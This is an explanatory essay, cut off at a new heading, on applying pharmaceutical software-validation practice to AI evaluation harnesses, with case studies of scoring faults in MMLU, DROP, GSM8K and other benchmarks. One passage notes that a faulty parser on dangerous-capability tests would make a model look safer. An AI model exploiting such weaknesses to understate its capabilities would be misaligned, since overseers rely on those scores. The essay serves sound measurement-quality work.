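# Computerized System Validation as a Model for Trusting AI Evaluation Software

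## What an evaluation harness does and what it means to validate software

Computerized system validation (CSV) is how makers of medicines and medical devices show, with documented evidence, that software is fit for its job and stays fit while they use it. A typical example is a laboratory system that calculates the strength of a batch of tablets. If the calculation is wrong, a bad batch can reach patients with a certificate that looks normal. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Commission therefore expect manufacturers to hold evidence about the software as well as the tablets.

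AI developers rely on software in much the same way. When a company reports that its model answered 82% of a set of biology questions correctly, a program probably sent the questions to the model, collected the replies, marked them and calculated the percentage. Such a program is called an *evaluation harness*. Developers publish the scores in safety and capability reports when they release a new model, and outsiders use them to judge how dangerous the model is or how much better it is than the last one. The field has no settled expectation that a developer should be able to show that its harness works.

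### One question on its way through a harness

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, examined 57 harnesses as software products, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They distinguish the harness from the *benchmark*, which consists of the tasks, the data, the reference answers and the metric. The harness is the software that carries out the measurement, and LM Eval and HELM are two widely known examples. They divide a harness's work into five stages: provisioning (installing the software and setting up access), specification (loading the model, the data and the means of scoring), execution, assessment and reporting.

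An invented multiple-choice question illustrates the stages: "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" The options are (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide, and the correct answer is B.

*Dataset loading.* The harness fetches the file that holds the item. Someone has already chosen the dataset version, which portion of it to use, and whether to use every item or a sample. The harness also has to interpret the file. Many datasets store the key as a number, and the number 1 means B if the count starts from zero and A if it starts from one. Misreading the key across a whole benchmark makes the score collapse, so someone will notice, but the same error in one subject out of fifty lowers the total by only a point or two. Loading is a common source of trouble. Of the user-reported issues that Zhao and colleagues trace to preparing inputs, 76.4% concern offline benchmark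 data that had moved, had the wrong format or failed in preprocessing.

The harness wraps each question in a prompt template. The template determines whether the options are labeled "A." or "(A)", whether the prompt includes an instruction to reply with one letter, and whether solved examples come first. For a chat model, it also determines whether the harness adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Each of these choices changes the model's input, so it can change the answer.

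In the model call, the harness sends the text to the model along with settings for the model version, the amount of randomness in its sampling, and the maximum length of the reply. A model that reasons at length may reach that maximum before it gives an answer letter. Calls to remote models can also fail for reasons such as expired credentials or rate limits, and a failed call can leave the harness with an empty reply.

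Some harnesses do not have the model write anything. They read off the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the highest. For an option $o$ with tokens $o_1,\dots,o_n$ and a prompt $x$, the usual quantity is

$$S(o)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}).$$

Each extra token adds another negative log-probability to an option's total, which penalizes long options, so some harnesses divide the total by the number of tokens, $n$. Suppose "nitrogen" has two tokens and a total of −3.0, while "carbon dioxide" has four tokens and a total of −4.0. Nitrogen has the higher total, but carbon dioxide has the higher average per token (−1.0 against −1.5). The scoring rule therefore changes whether the answer is marked correct, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

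If the model writes a reply, a parser has to extract the answer from it. For the reply "A common guess is oxygen, but the answer is B," a rule that picks the first standalone capital letter from A to D incorrectly returns A. Picking the last one correctly returns B, but the same rule would incorrectly return A for "B, not A".

*Mark.* The harness compares the extracted letter with the key and records the answer as right or wrong. If the parser finds no letter, someone has to decide whether to count the item as wrong, drop it, or ask the model again. The *scorer* is the part of the harness, including the parser, that turns one output into a mark. Questions with free-text answers often need a *model-graded scorer*, or judge, which asks a second language model whether the output meets a criterion. Of the 57 harnesses, 61.4% let the user set up a judge, and 89.5% offer fixed-rule measurement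 like the letter comparison described here.

Aggregation turns the marks into a score. If a model gets 820 of a benchmark's 1,000 items right and gives no usable reply to 40, its score is 82.0% if the harness counts those 40 as wrong and 85.4% if it drops them. The score also depends on the choice of average. On another benchmark, where a model gets 90% of 900 chemistry items and 50% of 100 virology items right, the average over items is 86% and the average over subjects is 70%.

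*Report.* Finally, the harness prints a score, and somebody decides how much context to include with it. Only 22.8% of the harnesses can attach any measure of statistical uncertainty. Even an error bar would leave out the effect of missing replies. For 820 correct answers out of 1,000, the sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points, but the score can differ by 3.4 points depending on how the 40 missing replies are treated.

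Longer tasks in which a model uses a web browser or a command line are harder to run than multiple-choice items, because the harness must also run a *scaffold*, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules the model works with during its attempt. About a third of the harnesses (31.6%) support this kind of interactive loop, and each rule in the scaffold is another choice that can change the score.

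Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues from the harnesses' public code repositories and judged 16,560 of them relevant to running an evaluation. The specification stage accounts for 41.4% of the relevant issues. Algorithmic errors, their term for code that runs without raising an error but returns a wrong result, account for 8.3% of the relevant issues, or roughly 1,370, and for 25.9% of those in the assessment stage. Configuration errors, in which a setting fails to take effect or has an unsuitable default, account for another 7.0% of all relevant issues.

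The issues include feature requests and questions from confused users, so these figures are not error rates for published scores. A language model did most of the sorting, after the researchers had calibrated it on a sample of 377 issues that they labelled themselves. The figures also cover only what somebody noticed, so they probably understate quiet failures. Crashes are easy to notice, but other faults may not be. According to the study, a harness mostly produces continuous averages where an ordinary software test would pass or fail, so a fault can shift a score slightly and be mistaken for a real result.

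### What regulators mean by validation

In machine learning, "validation" usually means checking a model on data held back from training, but drug and device regulators use the word differently. The consultancy RSM gives a common definition of computerized system validation (CSV), under which a firm must have written evidence, strong enough to leave little doubt, that a system does its intended jobs correctly and reliably. The wording comes from an older FDA definition of validation for manufacturing processes, which required evidence that a process would consistently make a product that met its specifications. One good result is weak evidence that a process or a program will work consistently.

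FDA now prefers the term Computer Software Assurance (CSA) for part of this work. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) describes CSA as a risk-based way of establishing and maintaining confidence that software is fit for its intended use. The effort should be no greater than the risk requires. FDA's steps for determining that risk are important for evaluation pipelines, but the definition has to come first, and it depends mostly on what "intended use" means.

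The *intended use* of software is the stated job it does, and software can only be judged fit for a particular use. FDA gives the example of a commercial spreadsheet. A manufacturer that only uses it to record the times and temperatures of a curing process may need only to assess the vendor and confirm that the spreadsheet is installed correctly. If the same manufacturer adds a formula to calculate statistics on whether the process is performing properly, more validation might be necessary. Buying a reputable product is therefore not enough, because the firm has to validate its own use of it. Similarly, an AI evaluation harness that is good enough for comparing two half-trained models may not be good enough for producing a figure that supports a model's release.

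As evidence of validation, FDA recommends a record of the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the testing done, the problems found, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, and the tester's name with the date. FDA considers testing alone often insufficient and emphasizes preventing defects during development. *Verification*, unlike validation, checks only that software meets its specification. If the specification of the parser above is "return the first standalone capital letter from A to D", the parser passes verification even though it marks the nitrogen answer wrong.

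FDA uses *validated state* for software that the manufacturer keeps in a state of control throughout its life cycle. In practice, this means the evidence applies to a particular version and its settings. FDA's sample record is for "Spreadsheet X, Version 1.2" and documents a failed test, the new input rule that fixed the problem, and the repeat test. If someone later changes the spreadsheet, the manufacturer has to be able to tell whether the old evidence still applies.

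Traditional CSV programmes divide much of the testing into three exercises, which are listed on a vendor's compliance page, The Art of Service's *FDA 21 CFR Part 11*. *Installation qualification* shows that the right version of the software, with the right dependencies and settings, is installed on the machine that will run it. *Operational qualification* shows that each function works as specified across the range of inputs it will meet, including bad ones. *Performance qualification* shows that the whole system does its job under routine working conditions. A harness could go through all three with little change to the concepts. Installation qualification would cover a pinned version in a fixed environment, operational qualification would run the scorer on replies whose correct marks people have already agreed, and performance qualification would be a full rehearsal on the real benchmark.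 Tool support is less consistent, since only 12 of the 57 harnesses in the survey by Zhao and colleagues offer a ready-made container image, the usual way to reproduce an environment exactly.

### Where the duty comes from

GAMP 5 and FDA's CSA guidance are the two documents closest to daily practice, but neither is legally binding. The binding requirements are in the regulations, and they vary more than the phrase "the validation requirement" implies.

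The main provision for US drug makers is *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). A firm may use computers in making drugs if it routinely calibrates, inspects or checks them under a written program designed to assure proper performance. It must check the input and output of records and data for accuracy, as often and as closely as the system's complexity and reliability warrant. It must also keep a backup of the data it enters, except where computerization has eliminated some of that data, such as the calculations in a laboratory analysis. In that case, it must keep a written record of the program together with "appropriate validation data", which is the section's only use of the word "validation".

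The 1978 text does not explicitly require every computer to be validated. The separate rule for medical gases, which CustomsMobile's *§ 213.68* reproduces, is more direct: systems that record, store or use data "shall be appropriately validated". The laboratory clause still suggests a parallel with AI evaluation, because a scorer, like the software the clause describes, replaces a calculation that a person would otherwise have done and left on paper.

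Electronic records have their own rule, known as Part 11. Paragraph (a) of the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* calls for validation of systems to ensure accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. Where this requirement applies depends on what FDA calls *predicate rules*, the other laws and regulations that require a firm to keep or submit a record.

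FDA has also limited its enforcement of Part 11. After complaints that broad readings of the rule raised costs and discouraged new technology, FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) announced *enforcement discretion*, meaning that the agency would not act against firms over Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying while it re-examined the rule. Part 11 stayed in effect, and FDA said it would go on enforcing the controls on access, authority and signatures. Any validation duty in a predicate rule also still applied. For devices, FDA states in its 2026 guidance that the discretion does not apply to the validation of production and quality management software.

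The requirement for device makers is the clearest of the American ones. Part 820 of the same title governs their quality systems, and since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 by reference. Under subclauses 4.1.6, 7.5.6 and 7.6 of the standard, a manufacturer must validate software used in production or quality management for its intended use, with effort proportionate to the risk. This covers software that automates inspection or testing, but not email or accounting programs.

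In Europe the text is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). GMP is one of several sets of good-practice rules for making, testing and studying medicines, which the industry calls GxP. The central sentence of the annex is "The application should be validated; IT infrastructure should be qualified." The annex uses "should" because it is formally guidance on how to interpret EU directives, which carry the legal force. Under the annex, manufacturers should also make changes only under a defined procedure and evaluate their systems periodically to confirm that they remain valid.

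Under the annex, quality assurance should not suffer when a computer takes over a manual operation, and an evaluation harness takes over the work of a human marker. The annex also states that automated testing tools and test environments should have "documented assessments for their adequacy". An evaluation harness is an automated testing tool, although it tests an AI model rather than manufacturing equipment.

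The EU and PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, published a joint draft revision of Annex 11 on 7 July 2025, with comments due by 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). The drafting group then had about 2,900 comments to work through, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors are aiming for the last quarter of 2026, according to their work plan as cited in GMP Publishing's *EMA*. Under the draft, as reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, manufacturers should validate systems before use and keep them in a validated state throughout their life cycle. If that wording survives, the European text will use the same term as FDA.

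### GAMP 5 and the CSA guidance

GAMP 5 is industry guidance from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), which published the second edition in 2022. FDA has long referred firms to the GAMP series without requiring them to use it. Its 2003 guidance on Part 11 lists GAMP 4 among its references, and its 2026 CSA guidance mentions the second edition of GAMP 5 in a footnote as a further resource. *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (Wyn and Clark, 2023) reports that the framework did not change between editions. ISPE did update the treatment of cloud suppliers, iterative development and automated tools, add an appendix on machine learning, and revise the software categories that firms use to sort the parts of a system.

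The second edition is also critical of paperwork. Wyn and Clark complain of compliance-driven "tick-box approaches", encourage exploratory testing alongside step-by-step scripts, and argue that a company keeps records because they are its own source of truth, not necessarily to show a third party. AI developers who picture validation as binders full of signatures have a fair picture of one style of validation, but the industry's own guide now argues against it.

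FDA's CSA guidance arose from similar concerns. Device makers had asked for clearer expectations and an approach that fit current software development. FDA issued a draft in September 2022. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that commenters liked the risk-based approach, but FDA did not take up their suggestions to align the text more closely with similar guidance. The final version, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (FDA, 2025), is dated 24 September 2025 and replaced section 6 of the agency's 2002 general software validation guidance. FDA superseded it on 3 February 2026, the day after the new Part 820 took effect, with a version that refers to the ISO 13485 subclauses.

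The CSA guidance covers only software used in the production and quality management of medical devices. It gives no recommendations for validating the software inside a device, and it does not set the approach for drug manufacturing records or for regulated records in general. It is also nonbinding, so a manufacturer can choose another method that satisfies the regulations. AI evaluation can reasonably borrow the guidance's way of thinking about risk, but that approach was written for one part of one agency's remit, and the obligation to satisfy the regulations does not come with it.

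### Is a safety score a regulated record?

A *regulated record* is one that a rule requires a firm to keep or submit. In 2003, FDA specified which electronic records Part 11 covers. It covers records that a predicate rule requires and that the firm either keeps electronically instead of on paper, or keeps electronically alongside paper and relies on for regulated work. It also covers records submitted to FDA electronically under predicate rules. It does not cover a record that a firm uses to generate a submission but does not submit, unless a predicate rule separately requires the firm to keep it.

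If a rule required an AI developer to submit a safety report to a government body, the score in the report would fall inside that boundary. The transcripts, the parser's output and the list of dropped items would fall outside it unless the rule named them too. That would be odd, because nearly every choice in the nitrogen example is recorded in those files but not in the final percentage. Drug and device makers have other duties that fill much of this gap, such as the accuracy checks of § 211.68 and the validation clauses of ISO 13485, but none of these applies to a company that makes neither drugs nor devices.

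Potency results and AI evaluation scores still serve similar purposes. Drug manufacturers use potency results to release batches, and AI developers use low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities to help justify releasing models. People who rely on these numbers don't see the software that produced them. If a score in a safety submission serves the same purpose as a regulated record, should the developer have to validate the harness that produced it?

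## Documented cases in which the harness changed the score

Whether AI developers should validate their harnesses depends partly on how far a harness fault can move a score. Some documented faults moved a score by a point or two, while others moved scores by 15 points or by more than 30. The people who found these faults have usually explained the mechanism in enough detail to follow. The best-known case dates from 2023 and involved no bug in the ordinary sense.

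### Three versions of MMLU

The model-hosting company Hugging Face ran a public ranking of freely downloadable models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the leaderboard's top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper on the model.

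Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to software. The leaderboard ran on LM Eval, the harness that the non-profit lab EleutherAI maintains. The LLaMA team had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley published with the benchmark. Stanford's HELM had its own version as well. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, five of which appear here:

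| | Berkeley's original code | HELM | LM Eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line naming the subject | yes | yes | no |
| Label before the question | none | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | none | none | "Choices:" |
| What counts as the answer | the most probable of the four letters | the letter the model writes | the option whose full text is most probable |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
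| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

The three versions score answers quite differently, though their prompts differ by only a few words. Berkeley's code compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so a model can be marked correct even if it would have written something else. Hugging Face illustrates this with a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote". HELM would have marked that reply wrong, because it lets the model write and then compares the text with the correct letter. All three versions put five solved examples before each question, which makes such replies less likely. LM Eval added up the log-probabilities of each option's letter and full wording, the quantity $S(o)$ from the previous section, and chose the option with the highest total.

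Under LM Eval's rule, LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points and fell behind Falcon-40B. Falcon-7B, which ranked last of the eight models under Berkeley's code, rose to fifth. Random guessing scores about 0.25 on a four-option test, so Falcon-7B did no better than chance under Berkeley's code but well above chance under LM Eval.

The experiment changed the prompt and the reading rule together, so it doesn't show how much each affected the score. But the scores from Berkeley's code and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points on every model, even though the two use different labels, which suggests that most of the gap came from reading the full text of the options.

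Hugging Face did not find a single best method. The version with the highest average compared letter probabilities, but that restricts the model to four possible replies and may inflate weak models' scores. Companies that sell access to closed models also don't always provide the probabilities. EleutherAI's contributors changed LM Eval to match Berkeley's code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. This resolved the leaderboard's problem, but Zhao and colleagues cite later reports of LM Eval and another harness, OpenCompass, giving the same model different MMLU scores, again because their templates and scoring rules differed.

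### A full stop in the wrong place

Later in 2023 the same leaderboard added DROP, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and then has to count, sort or calculate something from it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100. The staff became suspicious because good models, which normally do well across benchmarks, often did badly on this one. Users were suspicious too, and in the discussion under Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), one pointed out that Mistral 7B had given the correct answer, 10, and then written an imaginary next passage. The staff replied on 30 November that they had found other problems.

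Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* account of the investigation describes two faults. One was in how the scorer handled numbers. DROP's main score is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the reference answer. Before comparing the two texts, the scorer converts their numbers to a standard form, so that 10 becomes 10.0. It recognized a number only if an ordinary space followed it. Mistral's 10 came before a line break, so the scorer treated "10" and the next word, "Passage", as one piece of text and did not convert the number. The processed reply therefore contained "10" while the processed reference contained "10.0", and the overlap was zero.

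The other fault was the instruction that told the harness when to stop the model. It stopped at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 ended at 12. Not one of the five models that the investigators examined closely got a decimal answer right. Stronger models also suffered because they imitated the layout of the solved examples, giving the answer and then starting a new passage, which ran on until a full stop appeared. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a reply that gives the answer 10 and then starts a passage about a census, the tidied text has seven distinct words. Even if the number had matched, one correct word in seven gives a precision of $1/7$, and with a recall of 1 the usual formula gives

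$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{7}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{7}+1}=0.25$$

for a correct answer.

The investigators tried an approximate fix, cutting the stored outputs at the first line break and recalculating the scores. The new scores agreed well with the other benchmarks. But cutting text cannot restore the digits missing after a decimal point, and Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples. The full leaderboard update had already used eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP, and Hugging Face removed the benchmark.

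LM Eval followed DROP's official scoring code very closely, so its scorer would have passed verification against that code, but it was still unfit for ranking the models on the leaderboard.

### Correct answers that the scorer could not read

The leaderboard had a similar problem with mathematics, which was discovered because Alibaba's Qwen models scored far below the company's own figures. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that a better answer parser, Math-Verify, raised the average score by 4.66 points. Math-Verify then caused problems in LM Eval because the harness called it incorrectly.

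Reference solutions in the MATH benchmark mark the final answer with typesetting code that draws a box around it. LM Eval removed the box before passing the reference answer to Math-Verify, which needed the original markup to find some expressions reliably, so some correct answers got zero. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) is about a different problem, but its researchers noticed the fault during their experiments and submitted the benchmark's own reference solutions as if a model had written them. The paper reports a score of about 70%, where a working scorer should have given close to 100%. This is a *known-answer test*, in which the tester runs the scorer on outputs whose correct marks are already established. It needs no model and would have caught the fault before anyone used the scorer. Every LM Eval release before version 0.4.8 (August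 2025) had the fault, so MATH scores from those versions used with Math-Verify may be too low.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the score can depend heavily on how the harness extracts answers, even when all the code works as written. LM Eval applies two filters, one strict and one flexible, to the same outputs to find the final number in each reply. The strict filter matches only four hash signs followed by a number. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, ran 1,000 of the problems through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and got an accuracy of 0.232 with the strict filter and 0.566 with the flexible one. The model often wrote "#### $18", and the strict pattern does not allow a dollar sign. The strict filter rejected 617 replies, 336 of which another extractor marked correct.

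Singh mainly wanted to know whether compressed models, which store their numbers at lower precision to save memory, still match the originals. But the choice of filter changed more marks than compression did. On a smaller set of 200 problems, compressing the model changed the mark on an average of 28.7% of the items. Switching from the flexible filter to the strict one changed 45.5%, all from right to wrong.

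Removing the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points and raised the MMLU score by 4.5. Putting each solved example in its own conversational turn lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points. LM Eval does this automatically when the user asks for the chat template, so a user could report the score honestly without knowing about the setting.

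Singh calls this part of the work exploratory, and it covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The strict filter is reasonable for testing whether a model follows a prescribed format, but it is a poor measure of arithmetic. A reader who sees only "GSM8K: 23.2%" cannot tell whether the developer measured format compliance or arithmetic.

Unreadable answers lower some models' scores more than others'. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, simple pattern matching failed to extract an answer from 47.4% of the replies of a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters, but from only 3.3% of the replies of a Gemma-3 model with 4 billion. A larger model can also have a higher failure rate than a smaller one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rate was 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model and 21.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

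Safety tests use the same kind of parser. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside several production frameworks, which are ready-made software for building AI agents. If the usual extraction failed, the code accepted any standalone capital letter as the answer. A reply beginning "I think" could therefore count as a choice of option I on a test whose only options were A and B. Limiting the fallback to the letters A to E reduced an apparent gap of 48 points to 15. Relying on a single pattern introduced errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks on that benchmark. The study's main pipeline did not have the bug because it already checked each extracted letter against the available options.

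*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a less damaging fault, in which a scorer could not process the tests for eleven problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark and gave them all zero. When the researchers rescored the same outputs with a more careful test runner, the pooled pass rates rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points, which is still as large as some of the differences developers report between models.

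### Wrong results without an error message

A parser that finds no answer at least leaves a gap that somebody could count. Other faults leave a complete set of plausible marks.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in question answering, includes questions that deliberately give too little information, so the correct answer is some version of "unknown". LM Eval's BBQ code identified the "unknown" answers by hard-coded positions in a list. According to Zhao and colleagues, the code misclassified more than 8,000 answers when run on a dataset with a different distribution of answers. It raised no error. The case shows that a scorer can be sound on one dataset and badly wrong on a similar one. It does not show that published scores on the original BBQ were wrong, because those positions were correct for the data the task was written for.

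Zhao and colleagues also found an error in a formula. Hugging Face's Evaluate library has a metric for image segmentation called *mean intersection over union*, which measures how well a predicted region matches the true one. For each class it should calculate

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ the number wrongly assigned to it and $FN$ the number missed. The code left $FP$ out of the denominator, which turns the formula into *recall*. With 80 correct pixels, 20 missed and 60 wrongly included, the correct value is 0.5 and the faulty code returns 0.8. The result looks perfectly normal, and a model that paints half the image with the right label gets rewarded for it. A user discovered the fault by comparing the output with another implementation.

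In another case, a bug in LM Eval gave Llama-3.1-8B nearly perfect scores on every summarization task in the LongBench benchmark. A user found it by checking the scores against published results. The software that runs the model can also change the score. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, LM Eval gave Llama-2-7B 0.615 with one such program and 0.070 with another, because the two handled tokens and text generation incompatibly.

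Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a bug in a research harness of about 3,700 lines that they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part was in Python and another in Go. One of the two determined whether a script had succeeded, but a default value in the other hid that result, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, which check pieces of code separately, and integration tests, which check that the pieces work together, both missed the bug, as did inspection of the output. The developers had to investigate the database to find it. They don't say how much any score changed, and the evidence comes only from their own harness.

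Gilda and Gilda also describe a false alarm. They suspected the harness because scores on one task kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, but the language model was causing this by always choosing the same component for its solution. An odd score is a reason to investigate the harness, but it doesn't prove there is a bug.

Error handling can produce the same kind of false result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote the instructions for an LLM judge and kept whichever version came closest to human marks. One rewrite replaced the marking guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained none of the fields the parser expected, and the parser recorded a 3 for every criterion instead of reporting that the fields were missing. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human marks than the original judge's scores, so the average error fell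 from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program chose the broken instructions as the best.

### Prompt formatting

Changing the layout of a question can change a model's score even if the question's meaning stays the same. In the classic study, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied formatting such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they found differences of up to 76 accuracy points for LLaMA-2-13B when the prompt included a few solved examples. Larger models, additional examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. The 76-point difference is the extreme and a poor guide to a typical benchmark, but other early studies also found large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues with 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed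 the models' rankings as well as their scores.

More recently, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-following models on seven tasks, using five families of prompt wrapper and 140,000 generated replies, and found that some models were much more sensitive to the wrapper than others. The experimenters padded the prompts to a fixed length so that length would not explain the differences. Much of the difference in accuracy correlated with whether the scorer could parse the reply. If a new layout only changes how the model presents a correct answer, the developer can correct the score by running a better parser on the stored outputs, but this will not help if the layout makes the model reason worse.

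*dQwen3.5* (2026) reports smaller effects from changing only the markers around the code in MBPP, a Python benchmark. The score of one model with about half a billion parameters rose from 23.2% to 29.4%. Larger models generally gained less, and the largest model's score fell. The ranking stayed broadly the same.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 but still affected, and no format was best everywhere. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested four formats on 100 problems about electrical grids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct value on 37–38% of the problems in every format, but its average error ranged from 0.515 to 0.812. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one format on an initial set of 50 problems and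 with a different one on the set of 100. Each configuration had only one run, so the change could be chance. Both models have since had successors, and one narrow engineering task is limited evidence about the systems that developers are releasing now. A developer who believes a new model is insensitive to formatting would do better to test it on the benchmark in question.

When a model acts as an agent, the scaffold also affects its score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports differences of up to 11 points between scaffolds for GPT-5 on one software-engineering benchmark.

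### How common are these faults?

Individual cases cannot show which faults are common, because people write up the ones that surprised them. A study of 57 harnesses by Zhao and colleagues comes closer. They took 45 from a list that practitioners maintain and found 12 more by searching the code-hosting site GitHub with 25 key phrases. Each project needed at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and some activity in the past year. The researchers collected the issues users and developers had filed up to 6 January 2026 and sorted the 16,560 relevant ones by stage and root cause.

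Missing features caused the most issues (24.3%), followed by poor documentation (20.3%). Missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's internal state caused another 17.2%, and this was the only cause with more than a tenth of its issues in each of the five workflow stages. The BBQ and judge cases show what can go unnoticed without such checks. Algorithmic errors, in which code runs but returns a wrong result, made up 8.3% of issues. More than half of these errors (54.3%) arose in assessment, mostly in marking individual items and less often in combining the marks.

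The percentages are approximate. Two researchers separately sorted the 327 relevant issues in their sample of 377 by root cause and agreed 78% of the time before discussing their differences. The language model that sorted the rest matched their final labels 89.3% of the time. An issue occasionally has more than one cause, but the study records only one.

These are not error rates for published scores, because an issue tracker doesn't record how many evaluations people ran or how many of them a fault affected. Zhao and colleagues say they measured frequency, not severity, so a trivial slip and the BBQ fault each count as one issue. They looked only at popular open-source projects, so the sample excludes the private harnesses that large AI companies use for their own safety reports. Those harnesses may be better or worse.

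The count probably misses failures that went unnoticed, because few harnesses help users detect them. Only 22.8% can report statistical uncertainty, and only five of 57 (8.8%) can alert the user when a score drops between runs. If an update breaks the scorer in one of the others, a user has to notice that the scores changed and suspect the software rather than the model.

### Three kinds of case

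This section sorts the cases by what went wrong, because a test that catches one kind of problem can miss another. A *fault against a specification* is code that does not do what its documentation or definition requires. An *undisclosed choice* is a defensible setting that changes the score but that readers of the score cannot see. A *silent failure* occurs when something goes wrong during a run but the software still records an ordinary-looking value.

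| Case | Kind | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Image metric that calculated recall | Fault against a specification | A user compared it with another implementation |
| LM Eval's call to Math-Verify | Fault against a specification | Reference solutions scored about 70% |
| MMLU in three implementations | Undisclosed choice | A published score did not match |
| GSM8K's two filters | Undisclosed choice | Singh compared both on the same outputs |
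| BBQ's fixed answer positions | Silent failure | A user filed an issue |
| Failed scripts recorded as successes | Silent failure | The developers searched the database |

The boundaries between the three categories are not sharp. The image metric also gave no warning, and someone could call BBQ's fixed positions an undocumented choice that became a failure only on different data. DROP fits none of the three, because the specification itself was wrong for the job. Its scorer followed the official code, the method was public, and the low scores were easy to notice.

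Known-answer tests would have caught the problems with the image metric and Math-Verify, but they would not have settled the MMLU dispute, because each implementation scored answers as its programmers intended. The remedy there is to publish the prompt and the scoring rule with the result. To find silent failures, a tester has to cause failures deliberately, for example by running a script that is bound to fail and checking what the harness records.

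People found several of these faults because a score looked too low: LLaMA's on MMLU, nearly every model's on DROP, and Qwen's in mathematics. Developers and users had a reason to complain. On a test of dangerous capabilities, however, developers usually hope for a low score, and a parser that discards correct answers would make the model look safer. The people best placed to notice the fault would then have less reason to look for it.

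## Correct software and valid measurement are different things

A harness can follow its specification and still produce a misleading score, as the DROP case showed. When developers say that an evaluation works, they may mean any of three things:

- The code passes verification.
- The specification is a sound way to measure. The tasks are possible, the reference answers are right, and the scoring rule accepts correct work and rejects incorrect work.
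- The score supports the claim that somebody bases on it. This depends on *measurement validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the property that its users say it measures.

Zhao and colleagues call the reliability of the software and the validity of the benchmark "orthogonal", meaning that an evaluation can have either without the other.

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, has failed in all three ways. Each problem comes from an open-source Python project in which somebody reported an issue and a programmer fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The harness then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

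OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of each failure. In the original 2023 version of SWE-bench, some fair tests could fail on correct solutions because of a faulty installation, in which the harness ran the tests on the wrong operating system or the wrong version of Python.

A problem from the pylint project has the opposite fault. The task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to write but which isn't mentioned in the issue report. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails with an import error, even though the harness runs the tests exactly as specified.

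A pass can also be misleading even when the model follows the rules. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for a bug in the web framework Django from a fragment of the problem description, including the method name and the new condition. A harness would correctly mark that fix as right, but the pass would be weak evidence that the model can repair a bug it has never seen.

### How drug laboratories divide the work

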